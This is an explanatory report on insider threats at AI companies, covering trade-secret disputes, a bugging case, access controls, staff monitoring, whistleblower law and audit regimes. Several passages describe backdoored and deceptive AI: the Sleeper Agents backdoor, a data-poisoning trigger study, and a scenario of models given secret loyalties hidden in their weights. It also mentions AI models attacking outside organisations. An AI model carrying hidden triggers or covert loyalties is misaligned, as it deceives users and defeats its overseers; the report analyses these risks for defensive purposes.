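Apple and OpenAI have each accused employees who left for the other company of taking confidential information. Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware business io Products and two former Apple employees over what Apple calls a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. In October 2026, OpenAI told the same court that a former employee, who had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI, had sent more than 100 confidential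 files to personal accounts. The files concerned an unreleased device and included detailed images, manufacturing data and supplier information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026).

Apple replied that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has asked for time to investigate and may file counterclaims. The court has made no findings.

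OpenAI says that some of the files left the company on June 2, the employee's last day, and that it discovered this in a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. If this is right, it reflects poorly on OpenAI, because a company has most reason to check what employees are copying on their last day, and OpenAI might never have found out without the lawsuit.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

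The criminal case against Alfozan began with the discovery of an audio recorder, which OpenAI staff found on September 30, 2026, attached to the back of a television in a conference room that executives use. According to the US Department of Justice, somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors say cameras showed him near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to be there. They say he came back on October 5 and looked behind the television, but OpenAI had already removed the recorder.

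The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's security staff found a similar device in a bag Alfozan had left unattended. A chatbot account associated with his wife shared identifiers with his own account, and the complaint quotes prompts from it about building and hiding a recorder. Prosecutors also say he used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

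The press release doesn't name the chatbot or explain how investigators obtained the prompts. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI may have searched stored consumer chats to investigate one of its own employees. Its policy allows staff to open chats for security incidents such as this one.

OpenAI fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on October 9. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, under the same federal wiretap law that limits what telephone staff may listen to. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors say more charges are possible.

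The government has suggested a Saudi connection but has not filed charges over it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. When the royal wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan answered "100". He also allegedly said that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

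These messages are consistent with spying, but an ordinary job offer could produce the same ones, and waiting for one's stock is common in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors haven't said what he meant to do with the recordings. They may not know what the recorder captured, since its contents are encrypted.

The two sides also describe his travel plans differently. Prosecutors say he was days away from leaving on a one-way ticket to a country with no extradition treaty. The defence says he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months, and had an interview for US citizenship in November. After his arrest, his wife left on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending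 Trial* (2026), Alfozan's lawyers say her sister's husband, who works for the Saudi navy, booked it in his personal capacity.

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, calls the allegations "wholly out of character". He says there is no evidence of spying, the conference room was open to anyone who wanted to work there, and the electronics at Alfozan's home were for projects such as a smart litter box. His claim about the room contradicts the complaint, and OpenAI's door records and written rules could probably show which is right.

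Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, finding a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate's offer to cover the whole bond troubled Tse, who said it looked like "a blank check". On November 24, Tse granted bail of $1 million. Alfozan must pay half, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

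The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." His remark concerns what the government has shown so far. The bail ruling doesn't decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder, and he is presumed innocent.

In October OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. According to Moon, prosecutors alleged a month later that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI's did not cover other confidential documents.

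OpenAI also fired three safety researchers shortly before Alfozan's arrest. CBS News reported on October 1 that the firings concerned mishandled information. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and the researchers deny wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny doesn't link the firings to Alfozan. "Mishandled" can describe anything from sending files to a rival to keeping notes in the wrong folder. When a company accuses safety researchers of this, outsiders will also wonder whether it is punishing them for a warning, so it would be unfair to list the three beside Ding.

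### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

Fewer public cases involve tampering with a system than taking information from one. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours in China described an attack on 8,000 chips and losses of many millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

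A saboteur inside a training project is harder to detect than a thief, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. Colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug before they suspect a person. Chinese media reported a grievance over computing resources as the motive for the sabotage at ByteDance, but the company didn't confirm this.

By contrast, users discovered the edits to Grok's system prompt. Within hours of the May 2025 edit, they were sharing screenshots of Grok's off-topic answers about South Africa. In February, somebody had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and users found out by asking the chatbot about its instructions.

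It isn't clear that either edit was sabotage. The former OpenAI employee whom xAI blamed for the February edit may have thought they were helping the boss. The motive makes little difference to users, since one person's unreviewed opinion reached all of them at once.

### Why frontier developers are unusual targets

Most companies' secrets are hard to use without the people who made them. Someone who bought Ding's 2,000 pages would still have needed engineers, chip factories and several years. But a weights file is useful as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable machines. The file in the last section's example is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a credit card.

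A stolen model file loses value quickly because AI companies replace their best models every few months. A model taken in January may be outdated by summer. Knowledge of how to train models probably lasts longer, and people who change jobs carry much of it in their heads, which is legal.

Governments also want what frontier developers have, for both military and commercial reasons. A state can offer an insider things that a rival company can't, such as refuge from prosecution, and can threaten relatives who live in its territory. But nationality is a poor guide to who will cooperate. Abouammo, the convicted Twitter employee, was a US citizen, and nearly all foreign engineers at AI companies will never betray their employers.

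Sabotage could do more harm at an AI company than at most others because so many people use the same few models. Somebody who altered ChatGPT's weights would affect hundreds of millions of people, whereas a factory worker who tampers with cars can spoil only the ones built on their shift. The alteration could also be made much harder to detect than the edits to Grok.

Experiments have shown that such changes can stay hidden in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted training documents were enough to give models of several sizes a hidden reaction to a chosen phrase.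 The phrase only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

These researchers controlled their experiments from start to finish. An insider at a large company would have to get a change past colleagues who test and retrain the same model, without knowing what those colleagues will do to it next. No public case appears to involve an employee planting a hidden behaviour in a released model, but users would not notice a well-hidden one and so could not report it.

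### What an internal AI assistant adds

Many companies now give their staff an AI assistant that can search internal documents, data and calendars. OpenAI's in-house data agent follows each employee's existing permissions, so it grants no new permissions, but it can still greatly increase the access employees have in practice.

Suppose an employee has permission to open 100,000 documents, of which 20 describe a secret project. At one document a minute, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year. An AI assistant might find the 20 in a few minutes. Companies have often set permissions loosely because employees were unlikely to stumble on the salary list in an old shared folder, but an employee with an assistant can find it just by asking.

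The assistant can also combine individually harmless facts. Any employee may need to know where a building is, how many people a room holds or when it is free. Someone who collects these facts for the rooms where executives meet outside partners has the start of a surveillance plan. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked the productivity tool for this kind of information. BBC News, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, dated the questions from August 17 to September 16 and quoted one as "can you list today's meeting in this room".

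A question in that form suggests a tool that understands plain English, so it was probably an AI assistant, although the Justice Department doesn't call it one. The alleged questions were about rooms and people. The published allegations don't show that he used the tool to find the files he is accused of uploading or photographing.

The questions ended two weeks before anybody found the recorder, and no public account mentions an alarm before the discovery. The questions seem to have been useful mainly as evidence afterwards. They may be good evidence, because a typed question shows what somebody was looking for, while an ordinary log shows only which file they opened. But a new employee who often gets lost could ask nearly the same things, so the company would probably have to look for combinations, such as an engineer who keeps asking who will attend a meeting in which they have no role.

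An assistant also gives outsiders a reason to target ordinary employees. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's code through one employee's coding agent without needing that employee's cooperation. Someone recruiting an insider wouldn't need a senior employee, because a junior one with wide reading permissions and a good search tool could be as useful as a manager was ten years ago.

### How the number of people changes the risk

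If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of betraying the company, the chance of at least one betrayal among *n* people in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That would be about 5% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000 people (the last section's example), and 97% for the more than 3,500 employees who use OpenAI's data platform. Over ten years, a group of 50 would have the same risk as 500 people in one year, about 39%.

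The 0.1% is invented. For a very rough comparison, Twitter had about 3,900 employees at the end of 2015, and two known recruits among them would be 0.05%. That figure may be too high, because Twitter is a biased choice, being famous for this case. It could also be too low, because no company's count includes the people it never caught.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, but the known cases suggest that this is often untrue. Prosecutors say the same official cultivated both men at Twitter, and at least two of the call-centre workers who sold AT&T customers' details had the same buyer. A round of layoffs or a collapse in the share price could also tempt many employees at once.

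To see how much this matters, keep the average at 0.1% but let the years differ. In nine years out of ten, each person's chance is 0.05%. In the tenth, perhaps because a spy agency is running a recruitment drive, it is 0.55%. The chance of at least one betrayal among 1,000 people in a randomly chosen year is then:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9995^1000) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9945^1000) ≈ 45%

This is lower than 63% because the betrayals bunch together. The company still expects one a year on average, but it has more years without any and then a bad year with five or six. A company that has had several quiet years may therefore be less safe than it thinks. For 50 people, the chance of any betrayal in a year hardly changes, from 4.9% to 4.6%.

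Dependence between people's decisions weakens two-person authorisation more. If 50 people decide independently, the chance that two or more of them turn in the same year is only about 0.12%. If someone who has turned can persuade a colleague to help one time in ten, the chance of two people working together rises to about 0.5%, four times as high. The colleague doesn't have to be corrupt, as whoever scanned Ding's badge may have thought of it as a small favour.

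Shortening the list of people with access may also put more pressure on those who remain. A spy agency that could have targeted any of 1,000 people will concentrate on the 50. If this raised each person's chance of betrayal tenfold, to 1%, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 39% instead of 5%. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the risk is lower than the 63% for 1,000 people. Cutting the list therefore helps, though probably by less than the simple formula predicts.

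### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Whether this was strictly true depends on whether leaks count as theft. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

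Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so these leaks reveal little about how well a developer guards weights it hasn't shared. No confirmed theft of such weights appears to have become public between the report's cut-off date and early December 2026. OpenAI's statement about Alfozan is consistent with this, although "no indications" is the most any company could say so early in an investigation.

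The absence of reported thefts is good evidence that no angry employee has posted a leading model's weights for anyone to download, because people would be running the model within days and the leak would be widely known. It is weaker evidence against theft by a state, which would want to keep the theft secret. A state could run the model in a closed facility, and the developer's own copy would remain intact.

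The developer might not notice a theft, or might notice and not disclose it. US breach laws mostly require companies to report stolen personal data, not stolen trade secrets. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI from the press, more than a year after it happened.

The lack of public reports of a state stealing a frontier model is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen one at 30%, and thinks the public would have heard about such a theft one time in five. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26%. If the public would have heard four times in five, the estimate should fall to about 8%. One in five seems more realistic, because Google took more than a year to find Ding's first uploads and OpenAI needed a lawsuit to find the files it says went to personal accounts.

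## Arguments for and against restricting what AI staff can see

An AI company can limit the damage from theft, spying and sabotage by compartmentalising, which means dividing its work so that staff on one project can't see another. But this also hides information from honest employees, some of whom would use it to fix a model or report a manager. Almost everyone accepts some limits, but people disagree about who needs to see what and who should oversee the company's leaders.

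### The argument for compartments

The case for restricting access has three premises:

1. Each extra person with access adds risk.
2. Most staff don't need most of what they can reach.
3. Restricting them costs less in lost speed than the thefts and abuses it would prevent.

If all three are true, a company should keep cutting access until the next cut would cost more than it saves.

Giving more people access adds risk, but those people can also notice abuse by others, as a colleague did at Ring. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of abusing it, and each colleague with the same access has a 1% chance of noticing. With *n* people, the expected number of unnoticed abuses a year is *n* × 0.001 × 0.99^(*n*−1). That comes to about 0.009 for 10 people, 0.037 for 100 and 0.003 for 500. With these invented numbers, cutting the group from 500 to 100 reduces total abuse by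 80% but makes unnoticed abuse about 11 times as common.

For model weights, the total matters most, because noticing a theft afterwards doesn't undo it. If an employee reads strangers' chats every evening, catching them early prevents most of the harm. The 1% is also a high estimate, since people with access to the same database usually can't see what the others open.

There is good evidence that staff can access things they don't need. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder, used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. This is an allegation, but it is hard to see why an engineer would need that information. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to look for "overly privileged identities", meaning accounts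 that can do more than they should, presumably because it expects to find some.

A company could find unused access by comparing what each employee can open with what they opened in the past year. But some unused access is necessary, like an on-call engineer's permission to repair a system that hasn't broken yet. Researchers also can't always predict which other team's failed experiment would save them a month of work. Reuters reported that open research practices help AI companies recruit staff and encourage creative work, according to EconoTimes. That supports sharing code and research notes but not letting staff look up a stranger's conversations, so the claim that staff have access they don't need is strongest for chat logs.

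### What compartments cost in speed

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of restricting access comes from a July 2025 *Financial Times* report based on unnamed people close to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays its account of "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can see its code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff building OpenAI's o1 model could discuss it only with others admitted to the project.

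Tenting reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person said. OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed, which suggests that many of these problems came from compartments that were too broad. If a researcher has to join a whole project to see one chart, the company must either delay the work or reveal more than the researcher needs.

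Nobody in these accounts quantified the delay. OpenAI finished o1, which was among the leading models when it came out in 2024, under tenting, so the restrictions can't have been crippling. Tenting apparently didn't spread to everything, since Reuters' sources were still complaining about the shared code repository in November 2026.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the third premise doesn't matter in practice. He wrote that it is more important to AI leaders to "move fast than to be secure, even from our greatest national adversaries". His claim is about what companies will do, and it can be true even if the benefits of restricting access outweigh the drawbacks.

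Suppose that restricting access costs a company $20 million a year in delays and cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $300 million, the restriction saves it $15 million a year on average, for a net loss of $5 million. If the theft would also do $1 billion of harm to other people, the total saving is $65 million a year. The third premise is then true for society but not for the company. Competition widens the gap, because a month's delay costs the company more when a rival is close behind. But DePue's argument leaves out that a theft could also give that rival the lead the company gained by moving fast.

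OpenAI's recent behaviour partly supports him. Two employees warned executives about security months before the company's models attacked outside organisations, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time.

OpenAI did slow down after the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that type on hold, and accepted "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also said that a quarter of its product engineers had taken part in a security sprint, which fits what one of Reuters' sources had claimed. DePue's "can't" is therefore too strong, but OpenAI slowed down only after a public embarrassment,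 and mainly to contain its models, not to limit what staff could see.

### What safety researchers need

The people who look for dangerous faults in a model often need the access a cautious security team would most like to remove. Some of them study the calculations inside the model, which they can't do through a chat window. They also have a better chance than ordinary testers of finding behaviour an insider has hidden in the weights, so removing their access could protect a saboteur.

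Real conversations can also reveal problems that short invented tests are likely to miss. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long chats. Two months later it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A company that looked at none of those conversations would protect its users' privacy but know very little about whether its answers were making things worse.

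This is a strong argument against a blanket ban, but researchers don't need unlimited access. They can experiment on model weights using machines that don't let them copy the file. They can study conversations about suicide without being able to search for a particular person's conversations.

### Witnesses, and leaders nobody watches

One argument against restricting access is that employees can report only what they can see. The staff who complained about OpenAI's code repository knew how open it was because they could use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, warned in a memo that foreign intelligence services might be able to access its systems, and the company later dismissed him. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, according to Digital Trends. If a company strictly limited what each employee could see, fewer people would know enough to write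 such a memo.

Compartments can also concentrate access among leaders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how leaders might exploit this by giving a model secret loyalties, so that it appears to serve everyone while covertly advancing the interests of a few people. The paper rates leaders inside AI projects as a greater danger here than government officials or foreign adversaries.

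The danger grows as AI takes over building AI. Today a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need the help of engineers, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. If obedient AI systems did that work, the executive could tell them to hide the loyalty in the next model. That model could help hide it in its successor, and governments and armies might eventually depend on such models. A need-to-know rule would make this plot easier to carry out, because employees would be used to not asking questions.

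There is no public case of an AI company's leader secretly training a model to be loyal to them, and the full scenario depends on AI that can replace most of the company's researchers. The leader need not be unusually wicked today, since people can change once they have the chance to gain great power. The February 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt in Elon Musk's favour was arguably a crude version. Users could discover that edit by asking Grok, but asking wouldn't reveal a loyalty hidden in a model's weights.

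Supporters of restrictions can reply that least privilege should apply to leaders as well, since a chief executive has little reason to edit training data personally. The argument made by Davidson and his co-authors applies to restrictions that exempt the chief executive. They recommend rules against misuse, audits that look for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups, but they don't ask companies to open everything to everyone.

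### Vetting by nationality

The *Financial Times* also reported "enhanced vetting of staff" at OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The published accounts don't give the vetting criteria or establish that OpenAI screens people by nationality, but it is still reasonable to fear that it or other companies might. Design & Reuse, a chip industry site, mentions concerns that the focus on Chinese spying could feed xenophobia, but doesn't name anyone who holds them.

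Nationality is a poor filter even if the risk differs between groups. Suppose people from one country were four times as likely as their colleagues to betray the company in a given year, at 0.2% instead of 0.05%. A company that refused to hire them would turn away 499 honest people for each traitor. It would also have far fewer researchers to choose from. MacroPolo, a US think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States.

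Worrying about a foreign government is different from suspecting its citizens. Aschenbrenner has said that someone in OpenAI's human resources department called it racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. If that is accurate, that person confused the two. If a state threatens an engineer's family, the engineer is a victim as well as a risk. A company could apply the same vetting to everyone who handles model weights, whatever their citizenship, and promise not to fire anyone for reporting a threat.

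### Watching the staff

Restricting access and monitoring employees are separate choices, and a company can do either without the other. For example, it can limit who can open its files without reading anyone's email.

OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to a ChatGPT version that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files or channels containing the published information, lists who had access to them, and suggests where the leak may have started. The Information, which broke the story in February 2026, relied on one source, and it isn't clear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

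A leak investigation would have plenty of material to search. Former employees told Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used Slack to discuss their work. But if three articles each contained a fact from a different file, and a random 300 of the 3,000 employees had opened each file, about three innocent people would have opened all three by chance. Most of the people on a list of those who opened all three would then be innocent, even if the leaker were on it. The list would probably be longer in practice, because members of the same team tend to open the same files.

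Compartments make this kind of search more powerful, because if only eight people knew a leaked fact, there are only eight suspects. That helps a company catch someone selling secrets, but it also helps the company find an employee who told a reporter about a danger to the public, and the tool can't distinguish the two using only the article. People who are unsure whether something is wrong usually ask a colleague first, and they may stop asking if they think the security team can search the conversation.

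Meta monitored its staff for a different purpose, to teach AI how people use computers. In April 2026 it told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

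Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data. According to a security notice cited in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, 45,000 data tables had been exposed. They included private conversations and performance data, according to documents cited in the same article. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It suspended the programme and said taking part would be optional if the programme resumed.

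Monitoring had created a new store of sensitive material with the same access problem as the old ones. At a company that handles chat logs, software that recorded a support worker's screen would also copy any user's chat that was open on it. Logging who opens chats and weights gives a company much of the protection it needs without storing every keystroke. The incident also supports openness, because it took an employee who could see the exposed data to report it.

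### Whistleblowers and SB 53

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks from AI aren't yet illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets part of that demand. It protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract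 to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Someone who reports that engineers are reading strangers' chats would rarely qualify, and a supplier's rater probably isn't covered. The law also doesn't protect leaks to the press, which OpenAI's reported tool is meant to find. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but only if they reasonably believe that somebody broke a law. It is far from settled whether reading a chat out of curiosity breaks one.

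OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers prompted wider questions about who oversees AI companies (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). The company itself decides what information is confidential and who has mishandled it.

### Two requests for chats

Suppose a safety researcher asks for a thousand unredacted chats about self-harm, and the chief executive asks for one journalist's chats.

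| Request | Rule from those who favour restriction | Rule from those who favour openness |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand raw chats about self-harm | Refuse; offer summaries, invented chats or a small masked sample | Grant it, because a fault here could cost lives |
| One journalist's chats | Refuse, because no task requires them | Refuse, and make sure other staff can find out that the executive asked |

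Two-person authorisation could settle most of the first dispute if the approver understands the research. The approver should ask how rare the suspected fault is. If it appears in one chat in 100, about 300 randomly chosen chats give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a request for 1,000 is larger than necessary. If it appears in one chat in 1,000, the researcher needs about 3,000 chats for the same chance, so 1,000 is too few.

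The approver might grant access to 300 masked chats for two weeks, in a viewer that prevents copying. Masking can hide important details, such as dates showing that the user came back four nights in a row, so the researcher could ask to unmask individual chats, giving a reason each time. A strict defender of privacy would still want the users' consent first, and a worried researcher would still resent every day of delay. If the researcher finds someone who seems about to die, masking may prevent anyone from helping, so the company has to decide in advance whether it will ever trace a chat back to its user.

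In the journalist's case, both sides would refuse access, but the company's own policy might allow it. OpenAI lets staff open chats to investigate a security incident, and an executive could call a leak to the press one. In December 2022, ByteDance confirmed that employees trying to trace leaks had obtained the data of journalists who used TikTok. A better rule would bar anyone from opening a named person's chats to find a reporter's source. The safety team could still investigate if a classifier flagged the journalist's account for a cyberattack, but the chief executive wouldn't need to see the chats.

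A second approver is little use here if the chief executive can fire them. Under European data protection law, companies that must appoint a data protection officer may not dismiss or penalise that person for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An AI company could give someone with similar protection the power to refuse any request for a named user's chats. The approver also has to be a person, because if the executive's own AI agents can approve requests, the executive controls both approvals.

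The audit log needs the same independence, so executives' requests, including refused ones, should go to board members who don't work for the company. The log should also record on whose behalf someone opened a chat. Otherwise an executive can ask an engineer to fetch it, and only the engineer's name will appear. With those conditions, both camps could accept the two controls for chat logs, and probably for changes to weights. They would still disagree about code and research notes, because much of the benefit there comes from browsing, and people who are browsing can't say in advance what they need to see.

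## How outsiders can check a company's claims about access

A ChatGPT user can't inspect OpenAI's access logs. They have to rely on the company's statements, findings by auditors or regulators, or, for a few products, checks their own phone can run. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
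|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | What the company has promised | What staff actually do |
| Security certification | That the company ran the controls it chose, on the systems it chose | How many people those controls let in |
| Regulator's order | What the company has to do from now on, sometimes with findings about its past | Whether it obeys between inspections |
| Independent audit of access | Whether practice matched the rules during a stated period | Anything the auditor didn't ask about, and anything since |
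| Attestation that a user's device checks | Which software handled this request | Flaws in that software, and every system it doesn't cover |

A policy has some legal force because the FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers. But a vaguely worded policy is hard to violate. OpenAI's phrase "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" could describe 30 people or 3,000.

Regulators can demand logs and question staff. The public record on AT&T and Ring comes largely from such investigations, which took place only after the harm was done. A regulator's order is weaker evidence than a good audit because someone still has to check that the company obeys it.

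Attestation ranks highest because the user's phone repeats the check for each request and the company can't choose which requests are checked. But attestation can only show that approved software keeps staff out, so OpenAI can't use it to prove how many raters read ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### What a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit covers

SOC 2 is a report that accountants write about companies that handle other organisations' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company sets the scope of both. For SOC 2, its managers describe the system, list the controls they run, and choose which of five categories the auditor will examine. They must include security but can leave out confidentiality and privacy. For ISO 27001, managers decide which products, offices and teams the certificate covers, and explain any omissions from the standard's 93 listed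 controls.

A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor can't check every event, so they take samples. They might check whether a manager approved access for each of 25 new employees, and whether the company closed the accounts of some former employees. ISO 27001 auditors also sample records and interview staff. They return each year for a shorter visit and repeat the full audit every three years.

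A SOC 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, but companies normally show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. An ISO 27001 certificate shows little more than that the company passed an audit for a stated scope. Someone with a free chatbot account will probably see only a badge on a web page. OpenAI mentions its SOC 2 audit on a page for business customers, so the audit may not cover chats from personal accounts.

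Suppose a chatbot company gives 900 employees a role that lets them open any user's chat. Its written policy requires a manager to approve each new grant of the role and team leaders to review the list every quarter. An auditor picks 25 of the year's 300 new grants, finds an approved request for each, and confirms that the quarterly reviews took place. The company passes the audit even though all 900 employees can still read every chat.

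Under the SOC 2 criteria, companies should consider least privilege, and a tough auditor might ask why 900 people need the role. But the criteria don't limit how many people can hold it, and the company decides what access each job requires. The company may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the audit if it discloses this, so the audit might not cover the firms that employ raters.

The sample can also miss violations. If six of the 300 grants had no approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of those six about 59% of the time.

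Type II audits are still good at catching forgotten accounts and missing paperwork, and a company without basic controls would struggle to pass one. The auditor could also easily count the people on the access list and include the number in the report if the company asked.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview lists August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement and August 2, 2027 as the deadline for models released before the rules applied. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

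The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the most capable models, and its rules on insiders are much more specific than those in American law. For weights that the company hasn't released, a signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores them
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and check this at least every six months
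- limit how many people can reach them without going through a hardened interface
- run background checks on staff and contractors who have access to the weights, or could reasonably get it
- periodically test the integrity of its personnel.

The code counts senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models as insider threats, so it covers more insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. But each signatory sets its own security goal, may phase in the measures as its models become more capable, and may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The chapter also exempts any model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

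Signatories need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on their security measures, including how these compare with guidance such as RAND's. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which signatories may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their security.

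None of these security measures covers users' conversations. The chapter protects only the conversations of outside experts who test a model. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. Ordinary European users have to rely on general data protection law, which requires companies to guard personal data against unauthorised access, including by staff. Companies must also normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law doesn't require a regular independent audit of who reads chats.

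### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These duties don't cover a powerful model trained with less computing power.

Each of the three laws requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Internal parties include employees. But the company only has to describe its approach and then follow it, so a framework that let 1,000 people copy the weights could satisfy this clause. None of the laws defines "unreleased". It probably means weights that the company hasn't published,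 but a lawyer could argue that it excludes the weights of a model the public already uses through a chatbot.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act, uses the same wording about model weights but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the matter. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

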